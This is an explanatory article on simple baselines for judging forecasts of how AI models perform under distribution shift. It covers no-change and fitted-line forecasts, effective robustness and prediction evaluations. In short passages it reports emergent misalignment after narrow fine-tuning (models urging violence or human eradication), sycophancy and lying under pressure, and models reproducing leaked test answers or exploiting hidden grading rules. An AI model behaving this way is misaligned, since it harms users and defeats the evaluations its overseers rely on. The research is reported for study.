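# Simple baselines for testing claims to understand how AI models generalise

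## What a forecast of generalisation is and why it needs a baseline

Developers train a machine learning model by adjusting its internal numbers until its outputs fit a large set of training data, such as a million photographs labelled with the object in each. Generalisation is how well the trained model does on inputs outside that set. The standard way to measure it is to keep some examples out of training, as a held-out test set, and then measure the model's accuracy, which is the share of them it gets right. Held-out examples are called in-distribution (ID) because they come from the same source as the training data. High ID accuracy supports only the conclusion that the model will probably do about as well on further examples from that source.

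Once in use, a model meets data that come from a different source than its training data. Such data are called out-of-distribution (OOD), and the difference is called a distribution shift. Accuracy usually falls under a shift, sometimes by a few points and sometimes to the level of guessing. A forecast of generalisation is a prediction of how a model will perform on OOD data, made before the forecaster has seen the results. Researchers who claim to understand a model, perhaps because they have studied its internal computations, can test that claim by making such a forecast. However, someone who has not studied the model can often make a good forecast too.

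### Five kinds of shift

Even a careful attempt to collect the same data twice can produce a shift. In *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019) rebuilt the test sets of two standard image collections, CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, using the same photo sources and the original labelling instructions. Every model they tried was less accurate on the new images, by 3 to 15 percentage points on CIFAR-10 and 11 to 14 on ImageNet. Sampling error cannot explain these drops, because a test set of 10,000 images measures accuracy to within about one point. They attribute the drops to the new images being slightly harder.

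Corruption is a distribution shift whose strength researchers can control. In *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations*, Hendrycks and Dietterich (2019) applied 15 kinds of corruption to ImageNet pictures, including blur, snow and JPEG compression. They applied each kind at five strengths and kept the objects in the pictures the same.

Using a model in a new place or institution brings shifts that nobody designed. *WILDS* (Koh, Sagawa and colleagues, 2020) collects ten datasets with shifts from real applications, including one of tissue slides from several hospitals. A standard model detected tumours with 93.2% accuracy on slides from the hospitals in its training data and 70.3% on slides from a hospital outside that data.

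A category can also stay the same while its members change. In *BREEDS* (2020), Santurkar, Tsipras and Mądry tested models on subgroups that were missing from training. For example, a model might learn "dog" from poodles and terriers and then have to recognise Dalmatians. The models' accuracy fell by more than 30% in most cases, while human annotators' accuracy fell little. In a milder version of this shift, every subgroup appears in training but in different proportions than in the test, and researchers usually report accuracy on the worst subgroup. A model that flagged toxic online comments in WILDS was right 92.2% of the time on average, but 56.0% of the time on the demographic group where it did worst.

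In a spurious correlation, a feature accompanies the right answer in training but has nothing to do with why that answer is right. Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019), in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, put photographed birds on new backgrounds so that waterbirds mostly appeared over water. Only 56 of the 4,795 training images had a waterbird on land. A standard model's accuracy was 97.3% on average but 60.0% on the worst of the four combinations of bird and background.

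Some of these drops in accuracy combine the effect of the shift with the difficulty of the new data. If the unseen hospital's slides are harder for any model, accuracy would drop there even for a model trained on them. Koh and colleagues give the example of wheat photographs, where plants in some regions grow closer together and are harder to tell apart. Where they had enough data, they took the ID score from a model trained partly on the new source and tested there, so that only the shift could explain the gap. A forecaster usually has only the ordinary ID score and has to predict the whole drop, whatever caused it.

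### What there is to forecast, and how to measure the miss

The simplest forecast is a single number, the accuracy of one model on one set of target (OOD) data. A forecast can also be a ranking, such as which of fifty models will do best at the new hospital, or a rate of behaviour, such as how often a chatbot abandons a correct answer when a user objects. A forecaster who does well at one of these may do badly at another. In *Anticipatory Evaluation of Language Models* (2025), language models forecast benchmark scores from descriptions of the benchmarks alone. Their forecasts helped identify which benchmarks would be harder, but predicting exact scores remained difficult.

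Three measures recur in this literature:

- Mean absolute error (MAE) is the average size of the gap between forecast and result, here in percentage points.
- R-squared is the share of the variation in the results that a straight line fitted to the forecasts accounts for, from 0 to 1.
- Rank correlation compares only the order of forecasts and results, from 1 for the same order to -1 for the reverse. In Spearman's version it equals 1 − 6Σd²/(n(n² − 1)), where n is the number of items and d is the gap between an item's forecast rank and its actual rank.

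The same forecast can score well on one measure and badly on another. Recht and colleagues list old and new ImageNet scores for eight representative models. Suppose someone had forecast that each model would score the same on the new test set as on the old one. That forecast has an R-squared of 0.998 and a rank correlation of 0.98, since only the top two models change places, but its MAE is 11.5 points. It would have helped someone choose among the eight models, but badly misled them about how often the chosen model would be wrong.

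R-squared also ignores whether a relationship is positive or negative. *ODP-Bench* (Yu, Li and colleagues, 2025) compared ten methods of forecasting OOD performance on 29 datasets. In one case, a method's scores had an R-squared of 0.881 against the true accuracies but a rank correlation of -0.911. The fit was tight, but the models the method scored highest tended to be the least accurate.

### The prediction evaluation

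A forecast tests understanding only if the forecaster could not have looked up the answer. In *Evaluating Predictions of Model Behaviour*, a post for the research organisation GovAI, Alan Chan describes a procedure called a prediction evaluation. An administrator runs an initial set of evaluations on a model and gives the results to the forecaster, who might be the company that built the model. The administrator also prepares a set of test evaluations, typically with a wider range of inputs. The forecaster reads a description of these but cannot run them, and commits to a forecast. A judge then compares the forecast with what the model did.

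Chan's example is a licensing scheme. A developer applies for permission to release a model, and the regulator puts the developer's staff in a monitored room and asks them to predict whether the model will succeed at each of a series of tasks. If they predict poorly, the regulator could demand more testing or block the release. The regulator can also limit the staff's time, computing power or access to the model, so that they can score well only through insight. Chan warns against limits so tight that nobody could forecast how even a well-understood model would perform.

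Chan acknowledges that a developer unsure how its results will carry over could run more evaluations instead of forecasting. Chan also acknowledges that hardly anyone may be able to forecast such results, in which case testing one developer after another would be of little use.

Chance is far too low a pass mark for a forecaster. In the licensing example, Chan treats answers not much better than chance, near 50% on yes-or-no questions, as a sign of poor understanding. But if the model succeeds at nine tasks in ten, a developer who answers "yes" every time scores 90%. Chan's appendix sets a better standard, which is that the forecaster should beat a control group who know only basic facts about the model, such as its size and its training compute (the amount of calculation used to train it). A forecaster who does worse than that group probably does not have a strong understanding of how the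 evaluation results generalise.

A baseline is a simple forecasting rule, fixed in advance. A serious forecast must have a lower error than the baseline. The baseline serves the same purpose as a control group but needs no people, so its result does not depend on who took part, and anyone can recompute it.

### The case for baselines

A forecast needs a baseline because an observation supports a hypothesis only if it is more likely when the hypothesis is true than when it is false. Suppose a forecaster comes within two points of the result and cites this as evidence of knowing something about how the model works. If a rule that contains no such knowledge also comes within two points, a forecaster without that knowledge could have used the rule and done just as well. The forecast's accuracy is then no evidence of the knowledge. The forecast may still help someone decide whether to deploy the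 model, and the forecaster may still understand the model, but showing that understanding would take other evidence.

Even quite a crude rule can have this effect. Evan Hubinger, a safety researcher, raised the worry about prediction tests in general in *Towards understanding-based safety evaluations* (2023). One of his examples is a forecaster who just trains a similar model and watches what it does.

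How good a forecast looks depends on the baseline it is compared with. ResNet-152, an image classifier, scored 78.3% on the old ImageNet test set. Suppose an analyst studies its inner workings for months and forecasts a score of 65% on the rebuilt one. Recht and colleagues measured 67.0%, so the analyst is off by 2.0 points. That looks very good next to a forecast of no change, which is off by 11.3 points. But Recht and colleagues also fitted a straight line to the scores of all their models: new accuracy equals 1.11 times old accuracy, minus 20.2. For ResNet-152 this gives 66.7%, which is off by 0.3 points. The calculation uses no fact about ResNet-152 except its old score, so the analyst's forecast shows no benefit from the months of study.

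ResNet-152 was one of the models used to fit the line. A fair baseline would leave it out, although one model among more than sixty is unlikely to have moved the line much. The 95% interval around the measured score runs from 66.1% to 67.9%, so even a forecast of exactly 67.0% would have beaten the line by less than the test set can resolve. One model on one dataset is rarely enough to show that a forecaster beats a baseline, so analysts usually collect many forecasts and compare the two sets of errors as a ratio, called the skill score.

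Language models' forecasts of their own behaviour can be less predictive than simple baselines. *Strangers to Themselves* (Blandfort and Pawar, 2026) tested twelve models on nine evaluations of behaviour, including sycophancy, lying under pressure and misuse of tools. Each model forecast its own rates of behaviour under various conditions. When the models could see the exact test questions, their forecasts had an average linear correlation of 0.24 with the measured rates. Taken alone, that might suggest modest self-knowledge, but the average behaviour of the other models had a correlation of 0.53, without asking the model concerned anything. Asking the same question about "capable AI agents in general" gave 0.28.

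Blandfort and Pawar use the average to separate what models share from what is specific to each, and do not treat the 0.53 as a bar that self-forecasts must clear. On ordinary exam questions, only about 4% of the reliably measurable variation was specific to the model, so self-knowledge could add almost nothing. On some tests of whether agents follow policy, about 97% was. After allowing for the average, the self-forecasts still had a small correlation of 0.12 with behaviour, which could reflect self-knowledge or just a good reading of the questions. These are fair reservations, but they do not make the 0.24 evidence of self-knowledge.

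Extra information about the thing being forecast can even make a forecast less accurate. *Reading the Tea Leaves, Again* (2026) examines forecasts of how training runs will progress, which is a different task from forecasting OOD accuracy. The language model GPT-5.6 Sol had 27% higher error when given the full context of a run than when given the learning curve alone. Two other models did about equally well either way.

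How much a forecast can improve on a baseline depends on the data. *Accuracy on the Line* (Miller, Taori and colleagues, 2021) found that, on the hospital slides, models with 95% ID accuracy scored anywhere from about 50%, which is chance, to 95% at the new hospital. Predicting which of these models would fail requires more information than their ID accuracy.

### Four families of baseline

The rules that a forecaster has to beat fall into four families, which differ mainly in what they need as input.

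- Single-number forecasts use one figure for the target data, most simply the model's own ID accuracy, on the assumption that nothing will change.
- Trend lines use reference models, meaning other models whose results are already available: as Miller and colleagues showed, ID and OOD accuracy often lie close to a straight line across many models, and a variant based on how often pairs of models agree works without labels for the target data.
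- Confidence methods use the probability that a model assigns to its own answers, as when Guillory, Shankar and Ebrahimi (2021), in *Predicting with Confidence on Unseen Distributions*, estimated accuracy from the change in average confidence between ID and target data, an approach that Li, Kamnitsas and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Performance for Safe Deployment of Machine Learning Models*, refine by correcting the confidence separately for each class.
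- Scaling-law extrapolation fits a curve to the results of smaller models and extends it to the larger one, a technique that Chan expects developers to use for their own forecasts, so that in some tests the forecaster's method and the baseline may be the same curve.

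## Forecasting no change, and other forecasts that use a single number

The simplest forecast is that a model's OOD accuracy will equal its ID accuracy. This no-change forecast requires only the ID accuracy, which developers almost always have. Three other forecasts require little more information.

| Forecast | Rule | What the forecaster needs |
|---|---|---|
| No change | OOD accuracy equals ID accuracy | The model's ID score |
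| Constant drop | OOD accuracy equals ID accuracy minus the average drop on similar shifts | The ID score, and a record of drops from other models or earlier shifts |
| Previous model | The new model scores what its predecessor scored on the same test | The predecessor's score on the target data |
| Chance or majority class | Accuracy equals 1/k for k equally common answers, or the share of the most common answer | The number of possible answers, or how common each one is |

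### Expecting nothing to change

Other fields have long used such forecasts as baselines. Meteorologists compare their forecasts with persistence, the rule that tomorrow's weather will be the same as today's. Economists compare models of exchange rates with a random walk, in which each day's change is unpredictable and averages zero, so the best forecast of tomorrow's rate is today's. These rules use no knowledge of meteorology or economics, but they are hard to beat over short periods because little has time to change. Persistence is much easier to beat over longer periods. Similarly, a forecast that an AI model's behaviour will stay the same is harder to beat when the distribution shift is small than when it is large.

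Theory supports the no-change forecast only when the shift is small. Miller and colleagues cite a classical bound showing that ID and OOD accuracy can differ by no more than the distance between the two sources of data. One such distance is the largest difference between the two sources in the probability of any event. If this distance is 0.03, accuracy can change by at most 3 percentage points, but a large distance allows almost any change.

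Garg, Balakrishnan and colleagues (2022) proved in *Leveraging Unlabeled Data to Predict Out-of-Distribution Performance* that no forecasting rule works for every shift. In their example, a forecaster knows everything about the training source and the target inputs, but doesn't know the target labels. Two explanations fit what the forecaster knows. Some inputs may have become more common while the right answer to each stayed the same, or some classes may have become more common while each class looked the same as before. Any given classifier has a different error rate under each explanation. A forecaster therefore has to assume something about the shift, and the no-change forecast assumes that the shift will not affect accuracy.

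No change is the right baseline for a forecast that accuracy will fall, especially when nobody has measured a similar shift before. A developer who correctly predicts that a model will do just as well on new data has a weak claim to success, because that prediction is the same as the baseline and so can't beat it.

### How large the gap is in practice

The no-change forecast was too high for every model on the image test sets that Recht and colleagues rebuilt in 2019. On CIFAR-10, the size of the error depended heavily on the model. The best model's accuracy fell from 98.4% to 95.5%, while that of a model using random features, an older technique, fell from 85.6% to 73.1%. On ImageNet, the best model's top-5 accuracy (how often the correct label is among its five best guesses) fell from 96% to 90%, a loss equal to about five years of progress in the field.

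Recht and colleagues blamed these drops on harder images, not on years of tuning models to the old test images. If tuning had inflated the old scores, later models, which had been tuned more, should have dropped further, but they dropped less. When the researchers kept only the easiest of their candidate images, they recovered the original ImageNet scores almost exactly. A forecaster would therefore have needed to know how people selected the target images, and could not have learned this by studying the models.

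Outsiders rarely know all of a language model's training data, but they can use the model's score on a familiar benchmark as the ID score and a rewritten version of the benchmark as the target data. Recent gaps measured this way are about as large as those on ImageNet. In *Benchleaking Is Accelerating*, Qin, Xie and colleagues (2026) ran two models on 89 programming tasks and on versions of those tasks with small changes to the requirements or the starting code. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash's score fell from 75.8% to 62.5%, and Kimi K3.1 Pro's fell from 83.8% to 68.0%.

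Rewording alone can lower scores. *MMLU* is a collection of multiple-choice exam questions, and *Are Large Language Models Truly Smarter Than Humans?* (2026) tested six models on 100 of them, rewritten to refer to their subject indirectly. Accuracy fell by 7.0 points on average, but by 19.8 points in law and in ethics. The figures for individual subjects are rough because each subject had so few questions, but they suggest that a forecast of no change can be reasonable for one part of a test and bad for another.

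One reason for such gaps is that the first score may partly reflect memory. Qin and colleagues let models keep writing after answering a benchmark question and checked whether they reproduced other test questions that were not in the prompt. ERNIE-5.5-Flash-Base reproduced 96.3% of the problems in *HumanEval*, a programming benchmark, together with the reference solutions. When the researchers gave each model no credit for the questions it had reproduced, ERNIE's average over 20 benchmarks fell from 85.2% to 68.6%, while DeepSeek-V4-Flash-Base's fell only from 78.0% to 76.5%. This adjustment is deliberately harsh, since a model might have solved some of those questions without having seen them. Even so, a forecaster should check for leaked questions before treating a benchmark score as ID accuracy.

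A revised benchmark can also be easier. In *Benchmarks as Software*, Buchanan, Zhou and colleagues (2026) repaired 28 of the 89 tasks in *Terminal-Bench 2.0*, a test of AI agents that work on a computer. Some of the original tasks had hidden requirements, and others depended on software that had since changed. Across 19 agents, the new score was about 1.04 times the old one plus 2.1 points, so an agent that had scored 50% would gain about 4 points. The no-change forecast was slightly too low for most agents, but too high for the two weakest, whose scores fell. It was much too low for Claude Code with Claude Opus 4.6, which gained over 7 points more than the formula gives.

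### Subtracting the usual drop

Once someone has measured a similar shift, a forecaster can subtract the average drop from a model's in-distribution score. This is a much stronger baseline than forecasting no change. For the eight ImageNet models that Recht and colleagues list, forecasting each model's new score by subtracting the average drop of the other seven gives a mean absolute error of 0.7 points, compared with 11.5 for no change. The same procedure on their seven CIFAR-10 models gives 3.2 points, compared with 7.6.

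These calculations make the method look better than it would be in practice, because the drops come from the test set being forecast. A real forecaster would have to take the drop from another dataset. Subtracting the average ImageNet drop from the CIFAR-10 scores gives an MAE of 4.2 points, and subtracting the average CIFAR-10 drop from the ImageNet scores gives 3.9. Both are still much more accurate than forecasting no change. However, for the best CIFAR-10 model, the ImageNet drop gives a forecast of 86.9%, when the true figure was 95.5%. Forecasting no change would have had about a third of the error. Subtracting a constant ignores the fact that better models lost less on CIFAR-10, which a fitted line can account for.

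When drops vary widely between models, a forecaster who understands the models has more room to improve on predicting the same drop for all of them. In *SWE-Touch* (2026), nine models worked on programming tasks while users made conflicting edits to the code. Their success rates fell by 7.7 percentage points on average, but the drops ranged from 1.3 to 16.5 points. A forecast of 7.7 for every model would miss the largest drop by 8.8 points. Someone who could tell in advance which models check for changes made by others might do much better. On the rebuilt ImageNet, the drops were nearly equal, so knowing how the models differed could have improved the forecast very little.

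Forecasters can also use a constant drop when the grading changes instead of the tasks. The Decoder's *Half of AI-written code that passes industry test would get rejected* describes a study by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models. Four developers who maintain open-source projects reviewed 296 AI-written code changes. Their acceptance rate averaged about 24 points below the score from automated tests, after adjusting for how often they rejected human-written code that their projects had already adopted. A forecast of how often maintainers will accept a model's code should therefore have to beat a simple guess of 24 points below its test score. The latest of the five models studied was Claude 4.5 Sonnet, so the figure may not fit current models.

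### Repeating the previous model's score

Developers often forecast how a new version of a model will do on a test that the old version has already taken. The natural baseline is the old version's score, which, unlike the new version's ID accuracy, reflects how hard the target data are. This baseline works best when the versions are close together and the test conditions stay the same. Those conditions can matter as much as the model. Buchanan and colleagues found that a longer time limit closed a 20-point gap between two ways of running GPT-5.4 as an agent.

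When progress is rapid, a forecast of no change becomes useless within months. The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* reports that the top score on *SWE-Bench Pro*, a set of programming problems from real projects, rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. Repeating the earlier score would have missed by 57 points. Some of the rise may not reflect skill, since the analytics firm Artificial Analysis found that some models had copied solutions from the projects' histories, but anyone forecasting the score has to allow for that too. When scores rise this fast, a forecast that is more accurate than repeating the previous model's score shows little more than that the forecaster knew about the trend.

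A new version can also behave in ways its predecessor hardly ever did. Qin and colleagues checked whether models, while solving tasks, cited grading rules that appeared only in hidden tests. Kimi K3 did so on 1 of 63 tasks, and the newer Kimi K3.1 Pro on 9. The counts are small, but anyone forecasting from the earlier model would have had little warning of the increase.

### Chance and the majority class

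One simple forecast is that a model will score at chance, which is 25% on questions with four equally common answers. This is a very poor forecast for most useful models, so beating it proves almost nothing. It is harder to beat when a forecaster claims that a model will fail completely, as some tumour detectors did at a new hospital. If such failures are common, forecasting chance accuracy may be right quite often without any insight into why models fail.

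When some answers are more common than others, the accuracy from always choosing the most common one (the majority class) is a better baseline than chance. Suppose 95% of a hospital's slides show healthy tissue. A model that always answers "healthy" is right 95% of the time, so a forecast of 95% accuracy could be correct even if the model has learned nothing about tumours.

Chance accuracy can also serve as a floor for the other baselines. If a model scores 30% on four-option questions and the usual drop is 11 points, the constant-drop forecast is 19%, below the 25% expected from guessing. It is usually sensible to raise such a forecast to chance. But if the shift reverses a spurious correlation, the feature the model relies on points to the wrong answer, and accuracy can fall below chance.

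### When behaviour is supposed to stay the same

The no-change forecast applies to behaviour as well as accuracy. Developers often fine-tune a model (train it further on a small set of examples) to change how it does one task. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues, 2026) describes the usual expectation that little else will change. The corresponding forecast is that the model will give harmful answers to unrelated questions exactly as often as before.

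Jan Betley and colleagues showed in 2025 that this forecast can fail badly. They fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 programming requests, each answered with insecure code. When they then asked it questions unrelated to programming, it sometimes recommended violence as a way to make quick money or argued for eradicating humanity. Models trained on matched control data did not show this effect, which the researchers named emergent misalignment. They seem not to have expected it, since *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical* (2026) describes the discovery as an accident.

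Other groups have since found the effect with other training data. In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI (2025) fine-tuned GPT-4o on incorrect advice about subjects such as health, law and car maintenance. Each set of bad advice caused broad misalignment, but the matching sets of good advice did not. *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?* (2026) reports that models trained on narrow medical, financial and sports data gave misaligned answers 26.8%, 34.5% and 27.3% of the time, respectively, on 168 prompts from outside the training subject.

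The no-change forecast can also fail after training on harmless data. Gupta, Nutter and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, trained models on harmless but odd preferences. They found that 5.88% of coherent answers were misaligned after training on aesthetic preferences, and 4.52% after training on scatological ones. These rates are low, but similar to the 4.01% that another group measured after training on insecure code.

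Domingues and colleagues made the widest comparison, with eight models and thirteen datasets. They measured eight kinds of bad behaviour before and after fine-tuning, using only questions from outside the training subject. They expressed each change as a share of the room left for the rate to rise, so an increase from 20% to 60% counts as 0.5. The average change ranged from 0.565 for Ministral-3-14B to 0.001 for Qwen3.8-27B, and was near zero for models trained on benign answers to the same prompts. A forecast of no change was therefore almost exactly right for Qwen3.8-27B and for the models trained on benign answers. Qwen3.8-27B has an unusual design, and the fine-tuning method did not reach part of its network, which may explain its result.

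The choice of questions also affects whether the no-change forecast appears to hold. After training on insecure code, the eight models gave essentially no misaligned answers to Betley's eight original questions, but on the wider set, discriminatory answers rose by 0.18 on the same scale. A forecaster who checked only the original questions would have concluded that nothing had changed.

Researchers have now measured emergent misalignment many times, so "no change" is too weak a baseline for testing forecasts about training on bad advice. Across the eight models, this baseline's average error is 0.23 on the scale that Domingues and colleagues used. Forecasting that each model will change by the average of the other seven cuts the error to 0.12. This "usual shift" still has to come from comparable training data. Rao, Gong and colleagues (2026), in *An Emergent Mirage*, alternately trained a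 model on risky and safe financial advice. At first, a little safe advice seemed to protect the model against becoming misaligned again, but the safe answers were much longer than the risky ones, and the protection disappeared once the researchers matched their lengths.

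## Fitting a line from in-distribution to out-of-distribution accuracy

Subtracting the same drop from every model's accuracy gives inaccurate forecasts when strong and weak models lose different amounts, as they did on the rebuilt CIFAR-10. A forecaster can account for this difference by fitting a straight line that predicts OOD accuracy from ID accuracy. This takes more data than a no-change forecast, because someone must already have tested a range of other models, called reference models, on labelled examples from both distributions.

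### How to fit and use the line

1. Collect reference models that have the same training data as the model in question and cover a wide range of accuracies. Leave out the model in question.
2. Measure each reference model's accuracy on ID data and on the target data.
3. Convert every accuracy to the probit scale by applying Φ⁻¹, the inverse of the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal (bell-shaped) distribution.
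4. Fit a straight line through the converted points by least squares, which gives a slope and an intercept.
5. Convert the ID accuracy of the model in question, multiply it by the slope, add the intercept, and turn the result back into an accuracy with Φ.

As a formula, the forecast is Φ(slope × Φ⁻¹(ID accuracy) + intercept). In a spreadsheet, the functions NORM.S.INV and NORM.S.DIST do the two conversions.

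*Agreement-on-the-Line* (Baek, Jiang and colleagues, 2022) reports such fits for neural networks. For CIFAR-10.1, the rebuilt CIFAR-10 test set, the slope is 0.842 and the intercept is -0.216. If a new model has an ID accuracy of 95%, which is 1.645 on the probit scale, the fitted value is 0.842 × 1.645 - 0.216 = 1.169. The predicted accuracy on CIFAR-10.1 is therefore Φ(1.169), or 87.9%, whereas the no-change forecast would be 95%.

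The best CIFAR-10 model that Recht and colleagues tested scored 98.4% on the old images and 95.5% on the new ones, where the line predicts 94.4%. Their random-features model scored 85.6% on the old images and 73.1% on the new ones, where the line predicts 75.1%. The line is off by 1.1 and 2.0 points, while a forecast of no change is off by 2.9 and 12.5. The 2.0-point error is quite good, since the line was fitted only to neural networks and the random-features model is not one.

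The last two columns below give the line's forecasts for hypothetical models with 80% and 95% ID accuracy, calculated from the slopes and intercepts that Baek and colleagues published.

| Target data | Slope | Intercept | R-squared | Forecast at 80% ID | Forecast at 95% ID |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10.1 (rebuilt CIFAR-10) | 0.842 | -0.216 | 0.999 | 68.9% | 87.9% |
| CIFAR-10.2 (another rebuilt version) | 0.768 | -0.287 | 0.999 | 64.0% | 83.6% |
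| ImageNetV2 (rebuilt ImageNet) | 0.946 | -0.309 | 0.997 | 68.7% | 89.4% |
| CIFAR-10 with artificial fog | 0.834 | -0.228 | 0.995 | 68.2% | 87.4% |
| CIFAR-10 with artificial snow | 0.762 | -0.289 | 0.974 | 63.8% | 83.3% |
| Satellite images from later years | 0.952 | -0.163 | 0.998 | 73.8% | 92.0% |

A no-change forecast is a line with a slope of 1 and an intercept of 0. None of the lines fitted to these shifts is close to that, and they differ from each other. CIFAR-10.1 and CIFAR-10.2 are both attempts to collect CIFAR-10 again, but their lines give forecasts more than four points apart for the same model. A forecaster therefore can't safely use a line fitted to another shift.

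The method's main practical weakness is that fitting the line requires labelled target data. *Predicting the Performance of Foundation Models via Agreement-on-the-Line* (2024) points out that anyone who has such data could simply test the model on it. Agreement between models offers a way to estimate the line without labels. The weakness matters less in a prediction evaluation, because the administrator has the labels and can run the reference models. A judge can therefore compute the line's forecast even if the forecaster could not have.

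### Why the accuracies need converting

A straight line fitted to unconverted accuracies can predict values below 0% or above 100%. The line that Recht and colleagues fitted to unconverted ImageNet scores gives a negative accuracy for any model that scored below 18% on the old test set. The probit scale avoids this problem because it has no upper or lower limit. It converts an accuracy of 50% to 0, 84.1% to 1 and 97.7% to 2, so above 50% each step up the scale covers fewer percentage points than the one before. A straight line on this scale can therefore describe a drop that shrinks as models approach 100%. On CIFAR-10.1, for example, the forecast drop is 11.1 points at 80% ID accuracy and 7.1 points at 95%.

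Converting accuracies to the probit scale improved the linear fit for 66 ImageNet models in *Why do classifier accuracies show linear trends under distribution shift?* (Mania and Sra, 2020). The worst-fitting model was 4.4 points from the line with unconverted accuracies and 1.0 points from it on the probit scale. R-squared rose from 0.988 to 0.998.

However, a good fit may not depend on using the normal distribution. Mania and Sra got an R-squared of 0.997 from unconverted accuracies by fitting two straight segments instead of one line. *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification* (Taori, Dave and colleagues, 2020) used the logit scale, ln(p/(1 − p)), which has a similar shape to the normal-based probit scale. Either scale works, but a slope and intercept fitted on one give wrong forecasts on the other.

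### The evidence from 3,000 models

Miller and colleagues established this pattern in 2021 and called it "accuracy on the line". Earlier studies had seen it mainly on rebuilt test sets and with similar kinds of neural network. Miller and colleagues trained more than 3,000 models, including nearest-neighbour classifiers, random forests and several generations of neural network, and plotted each model's ID accuracy against its OOD accuracy.

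The points fell close to a line on many shifts. R-squared was 0.99 or more on CIFAR-10.1, CIFAR-10.2, ImageNetV2, CIFAR-10 with fog, and two other image collections with labels compatible with CIFAR-10's. It was 0.984 on satellite images from later years, where the researchers counted only the region with the lowest accuracy, and 0.975 on a task of judging an object's orientation in computer-generated pictures. On some other shifts, including the hospital slides, the points did not form a usable line.

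Miller and colleagues then checked whether the way they trained a model could move it off the line. They varied network size, regularisation (methods that discourage a model from memorising its training examples) and the settings of the training algorithm. They tested networks after every pass through the training data, and trained models on random subsets of 1% to 80% of the CIFAR-10 training images. These changes moved models up or down the line but not away from it, with an R-squared of 0.99 in each case. The researchers found the same on four other shifts.

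This makes reference models easy to produce. A forecaster with only one kind of network can get points over a wide range of accuracies by stopping training early or training on part of the data.

Miller and colleagues conjecture that on shifts like the one to CIFAR-10.1, the line gives the OOD accuracy of every model trained in the standard way on the ID data to within one percentage point. They regard their experiments as evidence for this, not proof. If they are right, a forecast that also used detailed knowledge of a model's architecture or training could improve on the line by at most one point, which is about the sampling error of a test set of 10,000 images.

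### Effective robustness

Researchers often claim that a new training method makes models more robust, and they used to support this by showing that it raised OOD accuracy. Taori and colleagues objected that OOD accuracy also rises when a method makes a model more accurate in general. They proposed measuring effective robustness instead, which is a model's OOD accuracy minus the OOD accuracy that the line predicts from its in-distribution accuracy, so a model on the line has an effective robustness of zero.

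In one example, a model's accuracy falls from 80% to 75% under a distribution shift, and another's falls from 90% to 76%. The second model has the higher OOD accuracy, but if these were CIFAR-10 models tested on CIFAR-10.1, the fitted line would predict 68.9% for the first and 80.6% for the second. Their effective robustness, which is actual OOD accuracy minus predicted OOD accuracy, would then be +6.1 and -4.6 points.

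The same reasoning applies to claims of robustness as to claims of understanding. Someone who claims to have made a model robust has to show that its out-of-distribution accuracy is above the line, because anyone could have predicted an accuracy on the line from the in-distribution score alone.

Taori and colleagues applied this test to 204 ImageNet models, 86 of which used a technique meant to increase robustness. Most of the techniques gave little or no effective robustness on rebuilt test sets and other natural dataset shifts. The main exceptions were some models trained on far more data. One trained on 11,000 image categories was 2.1 points above the line on the rebuilt ImageNet test set, and several trained on a billion Instagram pictures were 1.5 points above it. Extra data did not always help, since a model trained on 300 million images from a Google collection was 0.23 points below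 the line.

A bad model can also have high effective robustness. Suppose the CIFAR-10 model with 95% ID accuracy and 87.9% OOD accuracy guessed at random among the ten categories on half of its inputs. Its accuracy would fall to 52.5% on ID data and 48.9% on OOD data. The line predicts only 43.5% OOD accuracy for a model with 52.5% ID accuracy, so the damaged model would have an effective robustness of 5.4 points. Miller and colleagues note that anyone can construct models above the line this way.

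For this reason Taori and colleagues also report relative robustness, the change in OOD accuracy that a technique causes compared with the same model without it. The two measures gave opposite results for adversarial training, in which developers train a model on images altered to fool it. In a test that scored models on the worst of several neighbouring video frames, adversarially trained models were 6.7 points above the line on average. But among ResNet-50 models, a common design, adversarial training lowered accuracy on those frames by an average of 8.5 points. A useful technique should improve both measures.

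### CLIP and the choice of ID test set

In 2021 OpenAI released CLIP, an image model trained on 400 million captioned pictures from the web. It can classify images into categories it wasn't specifically trained to recognise. *Data Determines Distributional Robustness in Contrastive Language Image Pre-training (CLIP)* (Fang, Ilharco and colleagues, 2022) reports that CLIP's accuracy falls by 6 points from ImageNet to the rebuilt ImageNet, while most ImageNet models lose 12; no earlier technique had reduced the drop this much.

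Fang and colleagues concluded that the robustness of OpenAI's CLIP models comes almost entirely from their more varied training images. To test whether learning from language explained it, they recovered the original captions of 463,622 ImageNet training images. They trained one model on the images with captions and another on the same images with category labels. Both followed roughly the same line, and neither came close to the robustness of OpenAI's CLIP models. Fang and colleagues also trained a model on the pictures in YFCC, a large collection of captioned photographs, with almost no use of the text. Its effective robustness was similar to that of a CLIP model trained on the same collection.

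*Effective Robustness against Natural Distribution Shifts for Models with Different Training Data* (Shi, Carlini and colleagues, 2023) questioned whether the gain was real. ImageNet test images are ID for a model trained on ImageNet, but not for one trained on YFCC. The YFCC model therefore scores lower on them than its general ability would suggest, so the line predicts a low OOD accuracy, and the model looks robust when it exceeds that prediction. When Shi and colleagues instead used a test set drawn from YFCC as the ID data, the ImageNet models mostly appeared more robust than the YFCC models.

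Their remedy is to fit a plane instead of a line. The forecast then depends on both ID scores, accuracy on ImageNet and accuracy on the other training source, each with its own slope. With ImageNet as the only ID test, models trained on LAION, another collection of captioned images, had an average effective robustness of 5.96 points over four target datasets. Using both ID tests reduced this to 0.00, and reduced the figure for YFCC models from 2.59 to 0.77. On one target dataset, made up of art and other renditions of ImageNet objects, the MAE for models trained on ImageNet, LAION or a mixture fell from 9.23 points to 1.32.

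Adding a second ID score always improves the fit to the models used for fitting, so errors on other models are better evidence. For downloaded CLIP models trained on LAION, which were not used for fitting, the average error fell from 22.59 points with the line to 2.63 with the plane. The gain was small for CLIP models that the researchers had fine-tuned on ImageNet in the ordinary way. For those first trained on LAION, the error fell from 3.57 points to 3.27.

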